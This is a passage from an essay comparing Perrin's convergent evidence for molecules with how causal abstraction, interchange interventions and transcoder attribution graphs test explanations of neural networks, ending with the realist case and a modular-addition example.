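Perrin arrived at a value of 7.05 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number, N. He stressed that nobody could have been sure of the result beforehand. All the grains might have sunk to the bottom, which would have made N infinite, or they might have stayed evenly spread, which would have made it zero.

Einstein's formula seemed to fail at first. Theodor Svedberg reported displacements four to six times too large. Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex that moved almost three times too far, and found that a trace of acid slowed them greatly, although it hardly changed the viscosity. Perrin recalled that French physicists concluded without hesitation that Einstein's theory was incomplete or wrong. Then Chaudesaigues, a student in Perrin's laboratory, tracked grains whose size Perrin had measured exactly. In one series the mean squared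 displacement after 30 seconds was 50.2 square micrometres, which gives N = 6.6 × 10²³. Longer intervals and a second series gave values between 5.9 and 8.9 × 10²³, and acid made no noticeable difference. According to *A Visual History of Perrin's Brownian Motion Curves* (2021), Einstein wrote to Perrin that he would have thought such a precise study impossible.

Perrin compared his results with every other estimate he could find and gave updated values in his Nobel lecture. The numbers below are in units of 10²³.

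| Phenomenon | N in 1909 | N in 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, combined with compressibility | 6 | not listed |
| Viscosity of gases, combined with other properties | more than 4.5, less than 20 | not listed |
| Thinning of grains with height | 7.05 | 6.8 |
| Displacement of grains | 7.15 | 6.4 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 | not listed |
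| Mobility of ions in water | 6 to 15 | not listed |
| Blueness of the sky | 3 to 15 | 6.5 |
| Electric charge on droplets and dust | 6 to 9 (droplets), 6.4 (dust) | 6.1 |
| Radioactivity | 6.2, 7.05 and 7.1 | 6.2 to 7.0 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 | 6.4 |

Some of the 1909 estimates were too vague to provide much evidence. Those estimates later narrowed towards the same value, which is more convincing.

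The figure of 7.1 from radioactivity comes from a method close to counting atoms one at a time. Ernest Rutherford counted the alpha particles from radium by the flashes they made on a screen. Each particle is a helium atom, and a gram of radium together with its decay products gives off about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ of them per day. James Dewar had measured the volume of a day's helium as 0.37 cubic millimetres. A mole of gas fills 22.4 litres, about 60 million times that volume, so it contains about 7.1 × 10²³ atoms. The calculation does not involve resin or water, and it appeared only after Perrin had published his result, so neither result could have influenced the other.

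Ostwald announced in 1909 that he now accepted atoms, citing Brownian motion and the counting of electric charges in gases. The French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré, who had long treated atoms as one useful hypothesis among others, accepted them by 1912, arguing that physicists could now count them. Mach's opposition softened a little, but according to Preston he seems never to have accepted atoms.

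### The argument from convergence

Perrin thought that no unprejudiced person could consider this agreement without being strongly impressed. Written out, his argument has four premises:

1. Many methods of measuring N give nearly the same value.
2. The methods are independent, so an error in one would not produce the same error in the others.
3. If there were no molecules to count, the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.
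4. Nothing else explains the agreement equally well.

Therefore molecules exist, and there are about 6 or 7 × 10²³ of them in a mole.

Suppose that without molecules each method could have given any value between 10²² and 10²⁵, equally likely anywhere on a logarithmic scale. The chance that one method gives a value between 5 and 8 × 10²³ is then about 7 percent, and the chance that six independent methods all do so by coincidence is roughly one in ten million. The limits are arbitrary, but the probability would still be small with much narrower ones.

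The calculation depends heavily on the second premise. Perrin's three measurements on grains all assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. If this were false, all three could be wrong together, so they should count as weaker evidence than three independent methods would. The helium calculation does not need the assumption, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence than another experiment on resin would have been.

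Philosophers disagree about how much theory one has to accept in order to accept that molecules exist. Nancy Cartwright sees Perrin's argument as an inference from effects to their most probable cause. Mayo (1986) replies that one can infer such causes only by also inferring some laws about how they produce the effects. This seems right in Perrin's case, because the claim that molecules hit the grain gives no value for N without a law relating the hits to the distance the grain travels. A constitution claim therefore has to cover how the parts interact as well as what they are.

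A claim about what something is made of does not have to describe the parts completely. Perrin could be right that a gas contains molecules without knowing what molecules contain. *Atomism Vindicated?* notes that the atoms of modern science have an inner structure, so their discovery did not vindicate the old philosophical search for the ultimate pieces of matter.

### Van Fraassen's reply

Bas van Fraassen thinks philosophers have misunderstood what Perrin achieved. In his view, scientists require that any important quantity in a theory be measurable under some conditions with the help of the theory, and that different ways of measuring it agree. The kinetic theory had failed to meet these requirements for decades. He credits Perrin with completing the measurements, which made the theory properly empirical and ended doubts about whether physics should continue in this direction. Van Fraassen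 considers it "rather a strange reading" to treat the results as evidence that molecules are real.

He has two main reasons. First, each measurement relies on the theory, so someone who does not already assume that molecules exist will not agree that Perrin was measuring their number. Second, the theory described molecules as hard elastic spheres, which physicists already had good reason to doubt. That description was false, so Perrin's results could not have shown the theory to be true.

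Perrin even explained how to state his results without molecules. Suppose one law gives N as f(a), where a stands for things we can measure in one experiment, and another gives N as g(b), where b stands for things we can measure in a different one. Then

f(a) = g(b)

and N has disappeared. The equation connects, for instance, the decay of radium directly with the motion of resin grains.

The circularity objection is weaker than it looks. Assuming that molecules exist lets us calculate a value of N from each experiment, but it does not make those values agree. Van Fraassen accepts this, and says that the results are "up to nature". It is then reasonable to ask why they agree. We can decline to answer if we think science only needs to predict what we observe, but not if we want to know what is in the jar. The best available answer is that it contains molecules.

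Perrin knew which of his numbers depended on the assumption that molecules are spherical. He wrote that the estimate from gas viscosity might remain uncertain by 40 percent however carefully people measured, partly because it relied on that assumption. He saw no such limit for the method based on grains at different heights, so the best measurements did not depend on the false part of the theory.

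Twelve laws that contain N give 66 equations between pairs of laws, and all of them follow from there being a certain number of molecules in a mole. Removing N also removes this explanation, so that a relation between radium and resin, or between resin and the colour of the sky, is simply a fact. Van Fraassen is right that Perrin did not confirm the whole kinetic theory, but his objections do not defeat the case for the molecules themselves.

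### Why the ether did not survive

Physicists of the same period were similarly confident in the ether. Hertz called its investigation "the all-important problem in physics". The wave speed that Maxwell's vortex model predicted from electrical measurements closely matched the speed of light measured optically. If agreement between independent methods were enough to establish that something exists, the case for the ether would have been as strong as the case for atoms.

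But the two methods agreed only on a speed, which describes how light behaves. Nobody had measured the size of the ether's vortices or counted the idle wheels in a cubic centimetre, so there were no measurements of its parts to compare. N, by contrast, is a number of parts, so when several methods agree on it, they directly support the existence of those parts.

Physicists also had little success finding effects that the ether should have had. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along the direction of the Earth's motion with light travelling across it. Motion through a stationary ether should have produced a measurable difference, but they found almost none. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905, the year of his paper on Brownian motion, Einstein accounted for the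 same observations without an ether, which made it what Hertz would have called an empty relation.

### Four tests of a constitution claim

The histories of atoms and the ether suggest four tests for a claim about hidden parts, including the parts of a neural network.

Several methods that could fail for different reasons should agree on some property of the parts themselves, such as how many there are. Agreement about the system's behaviour is not enough, as the ether shows, and neither is agreement between methods that share a questionable assumption.

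A claim about a system's real constitution should correctly predict the result of an intervention that nobody had tried when the claim was made. Einstein's theory also predicted how fast grains should rotate, but he did not expect anyone to be able to check. Small grains turn too quickly to follow, so Perrin made resin spheres about 13 micrometres wide and used tiny bubbles inside them as markers. He dissolved urea in the water to keep the spheres from sinking. Their rotation gave a value for Avogadro's number of N = 6.5 × 10²³, although nobody had known beforehand even roughly how large the effect would be.

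The result should stay the same when researchers change their apparatus, materials or way of analysing the data. Perrin and his collaborators varied the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125 and used grains of very different sizes, but they still found a bias. René Costantin discovered that a nearby wall slows the grains, and measurements made further from the walls lowered the estimate of Avogadro's number, N, from 6.9 × 10²³ to 6.4 × 10²³. Svedberg reported that grains moved in regular waves with a definite length, but Perrin argued that the waves were an illusion. Svedberg had made the liquid flow so that each grain left a bright trail, and then measured a pattern in the trails that was not present in the grains' motion.

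Rival explanations of the same evidence should fail where the proposed one succeeds. Some authors believed, for instance, that suspended grains move only because they carry an electric charge. Svedberg tested this by gradually adding aluminium sulphate to a suspension of silver grains, which reduced their charge to zero and then reversed it, but their motion did not slow at any point. Researchers can exclude only the rivals they have thought of, however. In 1880, for example, hardly any physicist had considered that light might be a wave without a medium.

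## Explanations as working models of a network

Researchers can test an explanation of a neural network only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Two methods produce such explanations. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a short algorithm and check whether the network still matches it when they change corresponding parts of both. In circuit tracing, they train a more readable substitute for parts of the network and study the substitute. Both the algorithm and the substitute serve as mechanical models in the sense physicists used around 1900, though researchers sometimes claim more for them.

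### An algorithm and two neurons

Suppose a very small network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs a + b + 2c. A researcher suggests that it works in two steps:

1. Add a and b to get S.
2. Add 2c to S.

The outputs alone cannot show whether this is right, because a network that computed b + 2c first and then added a would give the same answers.

The network has two hidden neurons, with activations

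h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c

Its output is (3h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals S + 2c. Neither neuron stores S by itself, but the two together determine S = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/2. Researchers use the term "alignment" for a rule like this that matches activations with an algorithm's variables.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use such a rule to define when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Let τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's. Let i be an intervention on the network, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In simplified notation, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

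τ(Net(i)) = Alg(ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here Net(i) stands for all the values in the network after the intervention, and Alg(ω(i)) for all the values in the algorithm. One can draw the equation as a square:

```
change to the network    -- run -->  network's values
        | ω                                 | τ
        v                                   v
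change to the algorithm  -- run -->  algorithm's values
```

Both routes from the top left to the bottom right have to give the same result. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes.

Hertz's rule for images, C(f(s)) = f(N(s)), has the same form, with f in place of τ. But Hertz's rule describes nature running undisturbed from its starting state, whereas the newer equation must also hold when someone changes a value partway through. For example, a third neuron might store exactly a + b without affecting anything later in the network. Its activation would equal S on every input, so it would satisfy Hertz's rule as the counterpart of S. It would fail the newer equation, however, because changing S in the algorithm would change the output and changing the neuron would not.

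### Transplanting a value between two runs

The standard test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then transplants a value from the source run into the base run. For example, the base input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3 and an output of 9, while the source input (4, 5, 6) gives S = 9. If S comes from the source and c stays at 3, the algorithm gives 9 + 2 × 3 = 15.

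One does the same in the network by translating the activations of both runs into S and c, swapping in the new S, and translating back. This gives h₁ = 9 + 3 = 12 and h₂ = 9 − 3 = 6.

| Activations used | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Source run | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| S from the source, c from the base | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| h₁ from the source, h₂ from the base | 15 | 0 | 22.5 |
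| h₂ from the source, h₁ from the base | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |

The network outputs 15, as the algorithm predicts. Copying h₁ alone gives 22.5, because the pair (15, 0) translates into S = 7.5 and c = 7.5, and neither value occurred in either run. So a researcher who assumed that h₁ stores S would reject a correct algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) therefore treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment. Geiger and colleagues use the term "distributed interchange intervention" for the version that translates, swaps and translates back, because its target may be spread over many neurons.

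The rival algorithm, which computes T = b + 2c and then adds a, cannot be aligned with these two neurons. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce h = (6, 0), but T is 8 for the first and 7 for the second, so no rule can recover T from h. Examining the activations therefore rules out this algorithm, even though it matches the network's output on every input.

### Scoring an imperfect match

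Real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the transplant changes nothing, and the score measures only how often the two outputs agree without intervention.

The two scores can differ even in a tiny network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer in all four cases. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and transplanting each between 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagreed on six, so accuracy on the interventions was 26/32, or 81.25 percent. Further training on the interventions raised it to 100 percent. The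 network's four answers stayed the same, but it went through the algorithm's steps only after this training.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate a perfect match between network and algorithm on a larger task, in which the network has to output "true" if two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched, and "false" otherwise. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three shapes and four places there are 81 possible inputs, and 81³, or 531,441, interventions that transplant both intermediate results from separate source inputs. A network with weights set by hand agrees with the algorithm on every intervention. When researchers train a network on the task instead, they cannot tell from its weights whether it uses this algorithm. They can still find an alignment by running a computer search for a rotation of the activations, which combines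 many neurons as the half-sum combined h₁ and h₂.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits later work with extending this search to large language networks. No one can test every pair of inputs in such networks, so a high score on a sample is only evidence for the abstraction, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it that way. The score also means little without limits on the alignment. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports more than 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights when non-linear alignments are allowed.

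An algorithm that passes this test meets most of the definition of a mechanical model. It has definite parts, the alignment specifies what they stand for, and the accuracy score measures how well the algorithm matches the network. The definition also requires that the proposer not claim the parts exist in the system, and proposers differ on this. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* presents the method as one that "determines how it *does*, in fact, achieve its behavior", which is a claim about the network's real constitution. Someone who makes no such claim and wants only to predict what the network will do after a change can equally use the commuting diagram.

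### A machine that stands in for the MLP layers

Causal abstraction requires a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language network does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method from Anthropic that does not start from a hypothesis. It relies on a transcoder, a second network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The transcoder has many more hidden units than the layer, but only a few are active at once, which makes each easier to label. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations, a transcoder replaces the computation that produces them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits in smaller networks.

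Anthropic calls the transcoder's units "features". These units belong to the transcoder, so "units" is the safer word until someone shows that the network has them too.

In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the third MLP layer's output, for example, is

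ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the units that read from layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D is a table of learned weights. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ₃ and the real output y₃, does the same for the other layers, and penalises the transcoder for using many units at once. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research network and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial network from 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million units, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

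Substituting these estimates for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model that can run on any text. For the 18-layer network, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers chose fairly hard prompts, which the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a different network with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a small set of prompts from one kind of task. How well a replacement model works therefore depends heavily on the range of text it is meant to cover.

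### Error terms and frozen attention

Fifty percent is too low for someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original network, measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws from every other position, and the factors by which the network rescales its residual stream.

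With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder works as the network does. Suppose an MLP layer adds 10 to some entry of the residual stream and the transcoder adds 9. An error term of 1 makes up the difference. If a change earlier in the network would make the MLP layer add 14 but raises the transcoder's contribution only to 11, the error term stays at 1 and the corrected total is 12 instead of 14. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge further away.

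Freezing attention also limits the local model, which includes the information that attention moves from one word to another but not the reason it was moved. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to units that respond to text after "(b)", but does not show how the network picked out 1945.

### Reading and pruning an attribution graph

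Once attention is frozen, the effect of one unit on the input to another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the source unit × weight of the connection

A unit with an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 adds 0.6 to the next unit's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active units, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so influence can't be traced back beyond them.

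Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune the graph, the researchers first convert the arrows into shares, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a unit supplies half the input to another unit, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output, and the researchers keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one arrow in 500.

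Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is chosen for convenience. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting leaves 55 nodes and a looser one leaves 236. A person then groups nodes that seem to play the same role. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping, but tests this on only one model and a limited set of tasks.

*ADAG* (2026) instead builds the graph from the network's own neurons, so each node is certainly part of the network. But the method freezes the network's non-linear steps, so even this graph describes a simplified version of a single run.

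### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Their graph has two main routes. In the first, units that respond to the approximate size of each number activate units for a sum near 92. In the second, units for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a unit for that combination, which works like an entry in an addition table and promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the routes lead to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

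The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of a group of units' activations, put the resulting change into the original network, and let the network continue its computation. If the graph is right, suppressing a last-digit group should disrupt the last digit of the answer but leave the answer's size roughly unchanged.

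Suppressing the units for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. As expected, the approximate size stayed the same and the last digit changed. This supports the claim that Haiku handles size and last digit along separate routes, but not a detailed account of how the last-digit route works when damaged. If the 8 came from the network adding the remaining 9 to itself to get 18, then suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12. Haiku answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

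In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment closer to an interchange intervention. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the units for Texas and activated units for California that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". California plays the same part as the imported S in the small network, although the researchers had no complete algorithm to compare with the result.

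### How well the interventions check the graph

Some of these checks succeed almost automatically. Suppose a graph shows unit A exciting unit B, which excites unit C, which promotes a word. With attention frozen, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the same fixed weights produced the arrow between them. Weakening of C and the word is stronger evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse a unit's activation because setting it to zero changed too little, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect. Both choices make it easier to find the expected result, and the need for strong interventions suggests that the units capture only part of each mechanism.

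Their broader measurements are less open to such choices. On 20 prompts, they removed each unit in the graph in turn and compared its predicted influence on later units with the actual change. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph had ranked all the effects correctly. They also made matching changes in the original network and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The disagreement grew from layer to layer, which makes long chains in a graph less trustworthy than short ones.

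Larger transcoders were more behaviourally faithful, in that they matched the original network's outputs more often. Their explanatory faithfulness did not improve, since their responses to such changes became, if anything, slightly less like the network's.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a transcoder may reproduce a network's behaviour by different steps, just as different sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. The cross-layer design makes such shortcuts possible because a unit that reads an early layer can write directly to a late one. If this happened with the *Lion King* riddle, the graph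 would go straight from the film to Scar and omit Simba, even if the network used Simba as an intermediate step.

The addition example has a related problem. In a follow-up with researchers from several other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite separate evidence that language networks represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show a table of number combinations instead. The researchers suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such a geometric structure into many separate units. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a network added two particular numbers but need further work to show how it adds in general.

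Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something fundamentally different from the original. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, treat the graphs as hypotheses about Haiku. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, lower than the 35 percent quoted earlier.

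### From a matching model to a part of the network

In the small network, a successful interchange intervention shows that the output depends on (h₁ + h₂)/2 exactly as the algorithm's output depends on S. Comparing outputs alone could not show this. But the weight on a spring and the electrical circuit also passed a test of this kind, and only shaking the table, which had no counterpart in the circuit, revealed a difference between them.

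Causal abstraction excludes such disturbances by definition, because its equation covers only interventions that have a counterpart in the algorithm. Once the alignment is fixed, copying h₁ alone has no counterpart, so the output of 22.5 does not count against the algorithm. This is reasonable if the algorithm is meant as a summary, since a summary need not mention individual neurons. But even with a perfect score, S could be either a part of the network in its own right or a convenient way of describing two neurons that each do something else.

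The doubt about circuit tracing is whether the parts it describes are in the network at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first, and the original only if the replacement is faithful. It adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. This is a good objection to relying on the 50 percent figure, and would be even if the figure were 100 percent. It is weaker against the change from 95 to 98, because that change happened in Haiku, not in the replacement model.

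However, such an experiment supports only the arrows it tests. Maxwell took the rotation in his model more seriously than the idle wheels, and the parts of an attribution graph should likewise be judged separately. Haiku's separate route for the last digit has some experimental support, while the only evidence so far for most of the transcoder's 30 million units is that they help it imitate the MLP layers.

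## The case that explanations describe the real mechanism

Realists about interpretability think an explanation can describe the parts a network has and the steps it goes through, not just imitate the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into their definition of the field. They require a mechanistic explanation to be testable, to concern the network rather than the software around it, to give a chain of causes without gaps, and to be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities.

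They illustrate the last two conditions with everyday cases. Saying that the ether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off the desk, gives a chain of causes but not an ontic explanation, because there is no ether. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers only to real things, but doesn't explain how the atoms make it heavy.

Realists also have to say what a true explanation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that a network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structure it learned in training. Researchers try to recover this account. An explanation is then explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it gives closely match the network's activations at every layer, not only at the output.

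### How a thing could work and how it does work

The word "ontic" comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who argued in 1984 that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Later philosophers of biology and neuroscience applied this idea to mechanisms. In their view, as Williams and colleagues summarise it, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon.

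Carl Craver, one of these philosophers, distinguishes a description of how a mechanism could possibly work from a description of how it actually works. A favourite example is the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the pulse accurately. They derived the equations by imagining that potassium can cross the fibre's membrane wherever four charged particles are in the right position, but warned that the equations' success was not evidence for the particles. The particles were then part of a how-possibly account, like Maxwell's idle wheels. Biologists needed other experiments to show that potassium passes through a protein with four voltage-sensitive parts, which is close to what Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined.

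In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned the distinction into a requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Hertz's dynamical models do not have to meet this requirement. The two dumbbells, for example, moved identically although their weights and rods differed.

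### The argument and its weak points

The realist's argument has three premises:

1. Trained networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs they have not seen before, contain internal structure.
2. Researchers can find this structure by inspecting weights and intervening on activations.
3. An explanation that matches the structure step by step describes it.

Therefore such an explanation describes the network's real mechanism.

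Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to support the claim that networks contain structure. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Similarly, they think it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases well while its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world.

Maxwell's ether vortices led to a successful prediction but did not exist, which is a reason to be careful here. A network could also succeed by combining many rough rules of thumb, which would leave little structure to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics". The premise is therefore more plausible for particular networks and tasks, where researchers can check it, than for networks in general.

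Finding the structure is harder than having access to it. A pattern of activations may correlate with a property that the network never uses. Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt them:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, so that a probe can predict it from them.
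- **Use:** the network uses this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. If researchers patch in activations from an input that has the property, the network should be more likely to treat an input without it as if it had it.

The experiment in which Haiku answered "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas is evidence for the last condition, since the researchers made the network treat a city in Texas as if it were in California. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition as part of the definition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at some task. That may be right, but the condition is still useful as a test, because deleting activations can harm a network for many reasons, while one specific, predicted mistake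 is much harder to cause by accident.

Relying on step-by-step matching is a problem even with good experiments, because a plain copy of the network matches it perfectly at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a very similar case, the "straightforward explanation", which is a complete record of the network's computation on one input. They say it is not usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But their formula for explanatory faithfulness does not exclude it, so excluding it takes a separate requirement that explanations be simple.

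*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the second paper in their series, describes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it contains, the length of its description given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a table with thousands of entries could count as one entity, while a formula with five terms counts as five. Description length also depends on the reader, because someone who doesn't know what a cosine is needs a longer description of any formula that contains one.

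This objection does less damage to realism than it first seems to. The plain copy and a shorter description that leaves out details are both true of the network. Readers with different interests may prefer different descriptions, just as drivers and geologists prefer different maps of the same country, but that doesn't make either description false. In clear cases the choice of simplicity measure hardly matters, because a few cosines are simpler than 200,000 weights by any sensible measure.

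A simpler explanation usually matches the activations less exactly, so someone has to decide how much mismatch to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation may therefore count as faithful for someone who wants a rough idea of how a network works but not for someone who needs a safety guarantee.

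The objection is more serious for their claim that a network has only one ur-explanation. The no-miracles argument they cite does not support this claim. It would be no miracle if two true explanations both predicted every layer, though it might be one if a completely false explanation did. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists describe mechanisms at many levels. A neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at another. They conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than how well it mirrors a unique real structure. The existence of several levels is a good reason to give up the claim that this structure is unique, but explanations at each level could still describe something real.

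### Addition on a circle

The strongest case for realism comes from very small networks that perform a single arithmetic operation. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". A network that had only memorised answers could not have done this, so we have good reason to think there was some structure to find.

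Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network treats numbers as angles. In the formulas below, P is the number at which the sums wrap around, k is a whole number called the frequency, and w = 2πk/P.

1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
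3. Give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the highest.

On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Step 2 gives

cos = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
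sin = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the angle of 1 o'clock. The table shows some candidates' scores and why a second frequency helps.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answer. With two, the gap is 1. With 113 numbers, the gap from a single frequency would be even smaller, because the next-best answer would score 0.998.

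### Evidence from weights and deletions

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in several places. The weights that turn the input numbers into activations contain only six frequencies of any size, out of 56 possible ones. The weights that lead from the neurons to the answers contain five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The activation along one of the ten, for example, is roughly

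44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b)

where w₁₄ is the value of w for k = 14. If the two coefficients were equal, this would be exactly a multiple of the cosine in step 2. A multiple of that cosine explains 93.2 percent of the variation along this direction, and the other nine directions fit at least as well. Most single neurons also fit the pattern. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variation in activation.

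The researchers then deleted parts of the computation and measured the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answer. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. Keeping only the ten directions cut the original loss in half.

Oddly, the simplified version does better than the original. This suggests that the explanation omits leftover parts of the network that add a little error. But the lower loss shows only that the simplified version is better at addition. The match with the activations is better evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network.

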